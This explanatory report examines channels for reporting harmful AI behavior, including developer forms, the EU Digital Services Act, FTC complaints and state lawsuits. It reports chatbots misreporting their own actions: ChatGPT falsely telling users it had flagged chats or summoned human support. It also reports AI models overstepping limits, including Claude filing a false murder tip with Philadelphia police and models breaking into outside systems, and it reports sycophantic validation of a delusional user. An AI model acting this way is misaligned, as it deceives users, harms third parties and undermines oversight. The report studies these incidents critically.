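# Independent channels for reporting harmful AI behavior

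## What a harm report is and who controls it

A harm report is an account, usually from a user, a relative or a researcher, of something an AI system did that hurt someone or could have hurt someone. The usual place to send one is a form run by the developer, the company that made the system (EU law calls it the provider). In an independent channel, someone other than the developer receives, stores and judges the reports. Consumer protection agencies, technology regulators, public incident databases and bodies that coordinate the repair of software flaws all run such channels, and they differ a good deal in what they can do with a report.

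In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. She reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help in stopping the advice. She could not find a contact number for OpenAI, so she had not approached the company. The complaint became public after reporters at a technology news site requested the FTC's records on ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* has the full text.

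Gizmodo could not verify the records because the FTC had removed personal details before releasing them. The published entry includes a month, a state and an age range, but no model name, exact date or quotation from the conversation. It is written in the third person, which suggests that someone else wrote down the woman's account. It remains unknown whether ChatGPT produced the advice she described. The evidence that could settle the question was in her son's chat history and on OpenAI's servers.

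### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

People who write about AI failures use several overlapping terms for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form for reporting such failures. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. In the Utah case, the flaw would be a tendency of ChatGPT to go along with a delusional user, even advising against medication. The flaw would exist even if no one had yet come to harm.

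An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, such as the chatbot helping to make the son's condition worse. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as an unwell man confiding in a chatbot that endorses whatever he believes. Security professionals use "vulnerability" for a similar idea, applied to threats against software. A phrase that reliably made ChatGPT drop its medical cautions, and that an attacker could exploit, would be a vulnerability. The Utah case involved no attack, so a channel that accepts only vulnerabilities would not have accepted the woman's complaint.

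The definition of "incident" matters most in practice, and it varies by institution. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accept an "alleged harm or near harm event", which would cover the Utah complaint as it stands. The EU AI Act has a narrower category, the serious incident, which requires actual harm such as death or serious harm to a person's health. The complaint would qualify only if the son had become seriously ill and ChatGPT had directly or indirectly led to that. The paper also leaves open how to count a recurring failure. If one version of a chatbot encourages delusions in a thousand users, an investigator could record one incident or a thousand, and the choice would change any statistics based on the count.

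Researchers classify tests of AI systems by how independent the tester is from the developer. In first-party evaluation, developers test their own systems; in second-party evaluation, outsiders test them under contract to the developer; and in third-party evaluation, the testers have no contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel note grey areas between these categories in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The Utah woman was not an evaluator, but she was as independent of OpenAI as a third party. If she had found a form on the company's website, OpenAI's staff would have decided whether she was right, so the judgment of her report would not have been independent.

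### The path of a report

The software security field has been handling reports from strangers for about three decades. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A report about a chatbot needs somewhat finer stages because the developer holds the evidence and the product keeps changing. These stages are noticing, filing, storage, triage, reproduction, investigation, remedy, and publication.

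Developers can notice harm without a report by scanning conversations with automated classifiers, and they choose what the classifiers look for. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's investigators in early 2025 were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If the son's conversation went as his mother described, OpenAI would probably have missed it. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms, especially diffuse ones, come to light only when affected people report them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. Production incidents in a cloud service differ greatly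 from a delusion like the one in Utah, so the figure is only weak evidence here.

At the filing stage, the developer decides where users find the form, which categories it offers, and which fields they must fill in. The Utah woman never reached that stage. Other users have wrongly believed they had filed a report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the complete chats of Allan Brooks, a user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Another FTC complainant described similar false assurances about human support. Such assurances may be worse than a form nobody can find, because a user who thinks the company already knows has little reason to look for another way to report.

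Storage covers the report and the evidence behind it, which different parties can hold. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the technical context of an incident, such as the user's interactions and any changes in the system's task or permissions, from the organizational context, such as design decisions, safeguards and approvals. The Utah woman might have been able to access the conversation, since her son used her computer, but she had no access to OpenAI's records of what it had changed in ChatGPT that month or why. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer decides how long to keep those records.

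Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency, credibility and the body that should handle them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (through the company's own website, say, or another firm's product built on it). A session identifier also helps them find the log. Few members of the public would know to supply any of this. When the developer runs the channel, it also sets the priorities. In March, the same month as the Utah complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote the company's chief strategy officer as saying that this put the behavior "on our radar". The emails described wonder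 more than illness, so their importance was easier to see later. But OpenAI and the FTC each held different evidence of the problem that month.

To reproduce a report, a tester needs the same system and tries to make it repeat the behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on March 27, 2025, and another on April 25, which the company reversed on April 29. A complaint dated only "March 2025" therefore doesn't show which version the son was using. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it shut down the matching version for outside programmers. Some other dated versions of GPT-4o stayed available longer, and OpenAI tells customers that its sales team may in some cases arrange access to a retired model. Anyone outside the company who wanted to test the woman's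 account today would have to use a related model or ask OpenAI for help.

Even with the right version, one attempt to reproduce a reported output proves little. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a long conversation may produce outputs that a short test does not. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports on a model's outputs include a measure of how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. A researcher can measure this, but a parent reporting a harmful output usually cannot, and the lack of a measurement is not evidence against the parent's report.

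An investigation also asks why the behavior occurred, and the developer's advantage is greatest in answering that question. OpenAI's April update drew immediate complaints of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Staff reviewed the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. No outsider could have traced the cause that way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also learned that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that the update validated users too readily, and that the company went ahead after the update did well on measures of use. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. The public record of OpenAI's decision depends heavily on those interviews.

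In almost any arrangement, the developer controls the remedy. Under CERT/CC's division of labor, the vendor prepares the patch, while an outside coordinator can contribute advice and workarounds. OpenAI remedied the April update by returning to the March version, although Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The March version had gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model that outside experts judged safer. The company therefore repaired much of the problem, about five months after the emails. The Utah woman had made a narrower and more urgent request, that someone stop the advice to her son.

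Publication is the last step, and a developer that runs the channel chooses what to release, so even accurate figures can give a selective account. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and reported that 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are useful, and nobody else could have produced them, but they cover the period after the safer model arrived and so can't show how common the problem was in March. In a post quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, Adler wrote that companies are generally "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

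### Five tests of independence

These points of control yield five questions to ask about any channel: who receives the report, who keeps it, who judges it, who can compel the developer to hand over evidence, and who may publish. The third question covers both triage and reproduction, since both are forms of judgment. The fourth matters because an investigation depends on internal records. Noticing and remedy add no question, because anyone may notice a harm and only the developer can change a model that runs on the developer's servers.

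The table applies the tests to a developer's own reporting form, a coordinator like those in software security, and the Utah complaint.

| Test | Developer's own form | Security coordinator | Utah complaint to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | The developer | The coordinator, the developer or both | The FTC |
| Who stores it? | The developer | Whoever received it | The FTC, without the conversation log |
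| Who judges it? | The developer | The coordinator and the developer | The FTC |
| Who can compel evidence? | Nobody, through the form alone | Nobody; the coordinator relies on cooperation | The FTC, if it investigates |
| Who may publish? | The developer; the user can post a separate account | The finder, the reporter, the coordinator or the developer | The FTC; journalists can request records |

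A channel can do well on some tests and badly on others. The FTC is independent of OpenAI on all five, but an official who opened the Utah file would have found an allegation with nothing to check it against, and would have had to compel evidence before judging it. A coordinator can't compel evidence, but it can examine a well-documented report on its own and publish the result. Whether a channel can judge an allegation therefore depends largely on whether it holds a preserved report, meaning one stored with its evidence so that someone other than the developer can check it later.

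### Where the views divide

Advocates of the different channels disagree first about whether unverified reports are informative. A skeptic can point out that the Utah complaint is secondhand, that people in distress may misremember what a chatbot wrote, and that a collection of complaints doesn't show how often harm occurs. Sidhu and colleagues relay the argument that harms which seem insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate, so a recipient who discards weak reports also discards the pattern. The complaint and the emails to Altman, both unverified when they arrived in March 2025, give this argument some support because both pointed toward behavior that OpenAI later acknowledged. But this is one case picked in hindsight, and we don't know how many similar clusters of reports did not point to a real problem.

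They also disagree about who should hold the evidence. Leaving it with the developer makes every outside check depend on the developer's cooperation. Copying it elsewhere creates a second store of very private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from pseudonymized data. In Utah, the mother made the complaint, but the conversations were her son's. A channel that requested the log would have asked her to share his records, possibly without his agreement. The complaint does not give his age, so he could have been an adult or a child.

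The remaining disagreement is about who must act. The FTC had received the complaint but could not change ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which could, had not received it. The entry that Gizmodo published includes no reply or follow-up. One answer is to legally require developers to report and correct serious harms, and another is to require the agency that receives a complaint to respond to it. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. The center would have sent a report like the Utah woman's to OpenAI, but receiving it would not by itself have obliged the company to act.

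## Reporting to the developer first

If the Utah woman had found a way to reach OpenAI, its staff could have looked up her son's conversation, checked which version of ChatGPT he was using and restricted his account, all without asking anyone's permission. The FTC could do none of this on the day she complained. That difference is one argument for reporting to the developer first. The other is that the developer can fix a flaw without publishing details that would help someone else cause the same harm.

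Developers themselves make parts of the case for reporting to them first. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check users' prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme of voluntary disclosures by AI companies, adds that the company acts on its platform to limit the effects of misuse and builds the lessons into its models' defenses. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks for safety reports with "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, filing a report lets the company read both the input and the output so that it can keep its services from producing such content again.

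Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a developer can investigate with access to its own logs. After discovering that Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. No regulator or researcher could have run that search. But an earlier, smaller search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, so having to show its logs to someone else helped the company search them.

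A developer can also fix some problems quickly. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update within days because it had an earlier version to restore, though a safer default model took months.

Secrecy matters most when a report contains a dangerous method. Anthropic has a separate form for reporting universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safety measures across many harmful requests, and limits the form to those that draw out information about biological threats. Publishing such a technique before Anthropic had blocked it would give it to every reader. A parent's report of bad medical advice contains no dangerous method, so secrecy is a good reason to go to the developer first only for a small class of reports.

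### What users can send and what they get back

ChatGPT users can report a message by tapping the thumbs-down button under it, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help pages. Because the report starts from the message, OpenAI presumably receives the conversation too. The user would then not have to find the model version and session identifier that developers told Longpre and colleagues they need.

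OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, for reporting policy violations and illegal content. It asks for links where available and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, the specific law where possible. People can report a shared chat without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. A relative without an account could therefore report a chat if someone has created a link to it.

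On the web form, OpenAI tells reporters that they should receive a message confirming receipt. If the company acts on a policy violation, it notifies "the content owner". That makes sense when the owner is another user, such as someone who published a GPT (a customized version of ChatGPT) with harmful instructions. In a private chat, OpenAI's own model wrote the harmful text, so there is no other user to notify. OpenAI does not promise on the form to tell the reporter what it decided.

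| Route | What it accepts | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's thumbs-down button | A message in a conversation | No stated reply |
| OpenAI's web form | Policy violations and illegal content | Confirmation of receipt; notice to the content owner if OpenAI acts |
| Anthropic's safety mailbox | Safety problems, including erroneous, biased or offensive answers | No stated reply |
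| Anthropic's jailbreak form | Universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats | No stated reply |
| Anthropic's content form | Claude's answers or shared chats that break its policies or local law | No stated reply |

Claude also has a thumbs-down button, and Anthropic has told users that submitting feedback gives it permission to train its models on the conversation. A user who wants to report something painful but keep it out of training may hesitate. Google and Meta offer feedback buttons in their chatbots too. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for finding security flaws, don't suit an injured user well. When Google opened one for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers and asked people to report those inside the product.

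Developers also decide which reporters to keep listening to. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. Any channel needs some defense against large numbers of junk reports, but here the company being reported also decides which notices are unfounded. Australian users can use a form to complain that OpenAI has broken their country's Online Safety Act, and those complaints also go to OpenAI.

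### Notice duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of these courtesies mandatory. Under Article 16, hosting services, which store information that users provide, must let anyone flag specific content they consider illegal. If the person leaves contact details, the service must confirm receipt without undue delay. It must then decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the person the decision and how to challenge it. Online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' content to the public, must also run an internal complaint system.

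A notice under Article 16 can also expose the company to liability. If the notice is precise enough for a diligent reader to recognize the content as illegal without detailed legal analysis, the company now knows about the content and can lose its protection from liability by leaving it up. A complaint filed with a public database has no such effect, so even someone who distrusts the company has a good reason to write to it.

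The duties fit chatbots awkwardly because lawmakers had in mind content that one user posts and others see. A shared ChatGPT conversation or a published GPT is close to that, but in a private chat the model writes the answer and only one user reads it. The answer may also be dangerous without being illegal, as advice to stop taking a prescribed medication could be. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the European Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a search engine posing systemic risk. Designation would bring stricter duties on transparency and risk, but it would not by itself settle whether a private answer counts as hosted content.

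In its DSA report for February 17 to December 31, 2024, OpenAI states that it received no orders from EU member states under Articles 9 and 10, which let national authorities demand that a service act against illegal content or provide information about a user. Any illegal content OpenAI removed in the EU during that period therefore came to its attention in another way, such as a user's notice or the company's own checks.

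### Twenty reports from a simulated child

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's web form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful content online. Researchers created an account for "Mimi", a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and used software that made the account appear to be in Ireland. On September 16 they held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The chatbot's answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. The next day the researchers filed a separate report on each of the 20 answers they considered most harmful, and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

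OpenAI replied once, on September 24. The reply did not identify the report it was answering, offer any next step or address the model's behavior.

The result is striking, but CCDH tested only one company and one form, and it sent all 20 reports from a single account on a single day. OpenAI's staff may have treated them as one case and answered it once, which would also explain why the reply named no particular report. Even if the 20 reports were independent, one reply would be compatible with a true reply rate of up to about 25 percent. CCDH also could not tell from its inbox whether anyone at OpenAI had read the reports or acted on them, so its broader charge that the company "fails to act" goes further than its evidence.

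In some prompts the researchers told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation. This weakens the test as a measure of what the chatbot would tell a distressed child who did not use that excuse. It matters less for the test of the reporting form, although a reviewer reading the conversation might have taken it for a school project and given it low priority.

OpenAI's form now tells reporters to expect a confirmation of receipt. If it also did so in September 2025, the company either failed to send the promised confirmation for nearly all of the reports or sent one message, a week late, to cover 20 of them. The difficulty of judging conversations about suicide does not explain the missing confirmations, because a company can automate them. It is harder to say whether their absence also breached the DSA, because Article 16 applies to notices of illegal content and some of the reported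 answers may have been lawful.

CCDH includes no comment from OpenAI in its account of the test. The company did respond to the group's August 2025 study, in which researchers classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. According to MarketBeat, OpenAI said then that it was still refining how the chatbot can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations". The statement did not cover how OpenAI handles reports. Repeating the test with several developers, unconnected accounts and staggered dates would take few resources and would show whether the lack of response was limited to one form during one two-week period.

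### A false tip in Philadelphia

Unlike CCDH's fictional girl, someone harmed by an AI may not know which product was responsible. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

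The site marked the message as spam, and the tip never reached the police center that vets such information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports the police's account of what happened next. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, shut down the testing process responsible and added a new check for future tests. It alerted the police on October 7 and met them the next day. Anthropic and the police both made the episode public on October 9. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

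The people with most at stake were detectives and a victim's family. They weren't using Claude, so they had no conversation to flag, and they had no reason to suspect an AI model. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of the incident until Anthropic contacted them, and then found the submission in the site's records. A consumer agency or a public database would have missed it too, because nobody outside Anthropic knew there was anything to report. In this respect the case favors the developers, because only Anthropic could connect the message to its model.

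It took 72 days to do so, and then nine more to tell the police. Anthropic may have spent some of those nine days checking the facts, and it had several other affected agencies to notify. But once the police knew about the tip, they found it in their own records. An earlier, incomplete warning would have let them find it sooner. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those nine days following a false lead.

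The two sides also disagreed about how serious the incident was. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police answered that their safeguards had limited the impact and that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic was right about the outcome, but the police were right that the company deserved little credit for it, since the police site had stopped the tip.

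Anthropic did not name the organizations involved. It said that they had asked not to be named and that some had vulnerabilities to protect, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Readers know which city received the tip and how long the company took to report it because the police chose to disclose these facts.

The harm was slight, and the model was in an internal test, not a consumer product. But consumer AI agents also fill in forms on other people's websites, and the people who receive those forms would be no more able than the Philadelphia police to know what had written to them.

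### What the developer need not do alone

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, in practice only the developer can search all the conversations for similar cases, trace a behavior to a decision made in training, or change the model. These are strong reasons for a report to reach the developer quickly, but weaker reasons for it to go only to the developer.

An outside body could confirm that a report exists and keep a dated copy without needing access to the model. In CCDH's test, it would have given the girl a receipt on the first day. Outsiders can also judge for themselves how serious a harm was, as the Philadelphia police did, although they may need the developer's records to support that judgment. A developer that discovers harm to a stranger can notify that person before finishing its own inquiry, and someone outside the company could set the deadline for the notice.

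Sharing these jobs creates problems beyond the privacy risk of a second copy. A person in crisis is unlikely to fill in two forms. If a report describes a jailbreak that elicits information about biological weapons, sending out even one more copy could be unwise until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. A developer could spare users the second form by adding a checkbox to its own form that lets them send a copy to an independent recipient. Most reports contain nothing an attacker could use, so their copies could go out at the same time as the originals.

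A dated receipt also helps the user, who can go to a regulator or a court after a few weeks of silence and show that the company had the report. CCDH's researchers could do this because they had recorded what they sent and when. A parent who presses a thumbs-down button probably has no such record.

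## Complaints to consumer protection agencies

A user who has written to the developer and heard nothing can complain to a consumer protection agency. In the United States, this is usually the FTC or the office of a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Both accept complaints from anyone, including relatives and people who have never paid for the product. Those who think these agencies are enough argue that the agencies already have a law broad enough to cover chatbots and the power to demand a company's records, while a new AI body would have to wait for lawmakers to grant it both.

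Consumer law covers trade in general, so it applies to AI without mentioning it. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company* (2024), Ellen Rosenblum, then the state's attorney general, told companies to "think again" if they believed AI was unregulated. She listed Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, its privacy act and its equality act as laws that may apply. Less than two years later, her successor, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Florida's position is that such laws also cover free products. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's case against OpenAI, argues that users pay for ChatGPT with money or with "valuable consumer data". That argument would cover the Utah woman, who had paid nothing.

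The power to demand records matters even more. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, before filing a case. It could use one to obtain the son's conversation, the version of ChatGPT he was using and whatever OpenAI's staff had written about that version's faults. But people who file complaints can't make an agency use this power, and the way the FTC handles complaints makes it unlikely that any single one will lead to a demand.

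### Inside Consumer Sentinel

Consumers can report to the FTC through its online form or by phone. Their reports enter Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with other law enforcement bodies. The database also holds reports from other agencies and from private contributors such as the Better Business Bureau. By autumn 2025, more than 150 sources were supplying data each month, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025).

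The reports in the database are unverified, according to the FTC's *CSN Annual Data Book 2024*. Twice a year, the agency deletes reports that are more than five years old, so the Utah complaint should be removed in 2030.

Only law enforcement organizations can search Sentinel, but the FTC defines the term broadly. Under the FTC's *Privacy Act Statement* and registration rules, an organization qualifies if it can bring civil or criminal actions, make arrests, impose fines or revoke licenses. An approved organization appoints an administrator, who gives colleagues a passcode to register. They can then search the reports and filter them by source. The Better Business Bureau supplies reports but cannot read them. OpenAI cannot read them either, so a complaint about ChatGPT does not reach the company through the database. The public can see totals, which the FTC updates every quarter, and can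 request individual reports with the personal details removed.

The FTC does not reply to each complaint, partly because it brings cases against companies on behalf of the public and does not represent individual consumers in their disputes. Volume is another reason, as the agency received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. FTC spokesperson Juliana Henderson told FedScoop, in *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, that the agency uses complaints "to help target our investigatory resources" and to warn the public about fraud trends.

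This arrangement suits fraud well. When a sham merchant charges thousands of people, their reports share a name, a method and often an amount, which investigators can use to build a case. The successes that the FTC lists in the summer issue of *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) are of this kind. Federal prosecutors in New York convicted a man who had created fake merchant accounts for a $19 million credit card laundering scheme, and the FTC reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, which had processed payments for deceptive tech-support schemes. In both cases the harm was financial, and most of the money had been lost by the time anyone acted. But a mother whose son is being told by a chatbot to stop his medication needs a reply the same day.

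### Deception and unfairness in the Utah case

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC applies a separate test for each. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

An investigator in the Utah case would look first at what OpenAI had told the public. Florida's lawyers reproduce posts in which the company promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare, and they allege that its advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. If OpenAI was making similar claims in March 2025, its failure to disclose ChatGPT's tendency to agree with delusional users could count as a deceptive omission. It is harder to show that the advice to the son meets this test, because a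 court would first have to accept the chatbot's output as a claim by OpenAI.

Another complaint, which Gizmodo published in full, fits it better. A paying user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure reported that ChatGPT said it was contacting human support every hour and told the user to rest because help was coming. If the account is accurate, the chatbot made a false statement about OpenAI's own service, and the customer relied on it.

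A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Going without prescribed medication can endanger a person's health, so the Utah complaint probably describes a substantial injury. Substantial injury would be harder to show in complaints about distress alone, since the FTC has traditionally given emotional harm less weight.

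OpenAI could argue that the family could have avoided the injury by closing the account or locking the computer. This argument is weak for the son, because a man in a delusional state cannot easily recognize the danger. It is somewhat stronger for his mother, who owned the computer, although she may not have been able to supervise an adult.

The hardest part for the FTC would be weighing what hundreds of millions of people gained from an agreeable chatbot against the harm to a vulnerable minority, because it would have to judge OpenAI's practice as a whole. Internal warnings would help the agency's case, but the best-known one concerned the update of late April 2025, a month after the Utah complaint. Investigators would need to find out what the company knew about the March version, which the complaint could not establish.

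State law can give judges more room than the FTC's test does to find a practice unfair. Florida's lawyers plead the three parts of the federal test, arguing that users cannot avoid the harm because OpenAI makes no effort to warn them. But they also rely on a broader standard from a Florida Supreme Court ruling, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers".

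### What people complained about

Two news outlets have used public records requests to obtain complaints about chatbots. Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some were about fake ChatGPT websites or trouble canceling a subscription. Others described bad instructions. One person said their puppy fell ill after ChatGPT gave feeding advice, and another reported burning skin after following its directions for cleaning a washing machine.

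FedScoop's release contained about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Several were about money, including one from a customer who paid $100 a month for Claude and reported that nearly every session ended after a few responses. Some people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. A parent who had been talking to ChatGPT after a son's funeral wrote that it had "confessed" to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The two releases may overlap, so adding their totals would probably count some complaints twice.

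Only a small share of the complaints alleged severe psychological harm. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports seven complaints to the FTC alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. The Utah complaint is one of them.

The seven complaints are not a measure of how rare the problem is. OpenAI later estimated that tens of thousands of times as many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate is worldwide and does not imply that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but most people in such a state would be unlikely to think of writing to a trade regulator.

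Neither outlet counted how many complainants had failed to reach the company, though FedScoop mentions absent customer support among the complaints. The Utah woman had found no telephone number, and the Claude customer had written to Anthropic repeatedly without an answer. Such people used the FTC in place of customer service, and some seem to have expected it to respond as customer service would. A user in Virginia, who had gone without sleep for more than 24 hours believing that assassins were in pursuit, wanted contact from a human at OpenAI, an investigation of the chat logs and compensation. The user also asked for the matter to go to the company's trust and safety leadership, but Sentinel has no mechanism for handling any of these requests.

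The complaints also vary greatly in their value as evidence. A user in Washington State gave the date, the model's name, the session length of 57 minutes and the number of exchanges, 71, which is far more detail than the Utah entry contains. But the same text ends with the claim that it is "admissible testimony from within the system itself", and it reads as though ChatGPT drafted at least part of it. An investigator would need the original conversation to separate what happened from what the chatbot wrote about it afterward. The grieving parent kept screenshots but deleted all the conversations, which is understandable but may have removed the best evidence.

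Henderson did not tell FedScoop whether the FTC was using the complaints to investigate any AI service.

### From letters to lawsuits

Public action began with letters warning a dozen AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced on August 25, 2025, that she had joined a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general in the warning. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistants to "flirt" with children as young as eight.

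In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. Attorneys general sent another bipartisan letter in December. It concerned harm to vulnerable people more generally, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

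On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI after one of its experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

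On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Nineteen months earlier, the Utah woman had described ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice and doing something close to encouraging paranoia.

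Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2.035 billion, but no court has awarded anything. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work*, reports that Oregon also wants civil penalties for each willful violation and a court order requiring stronger age checks, clearer warnings and parental alerts that work as OpenAI promised.

Such suits can change a product, but they can take years. A coalition of 42 attorneys general began litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of a settlement that Fortune puts at $18 billion. If the OpenAI cases move at a similar pace, they will end in about 2029, probably long after the models they concern have been retired.

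The October group was much smaller than the Meta coalition, and all of its attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans. Oregon's decision to sue a month later makes the effort look less partisan. Still, each attorney general decides whether to act, and complainants cannot require them to.

### Where the states found their evidence

If consumer complaints were driving these cases, some would probably appear in the court filings. Florida's lawyers attach 128 footnotes to their account of the facts, and none cites a complaint that a consumer had filed with the state or the FTC. They cite newspapers and magazines, OpenAI's own statements, academic studies, and the filings of families who had already sued. They rely on a single *New Yorker* article for much of what they allege about Altman. They state that they have personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and make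 the other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but has not witnessed.

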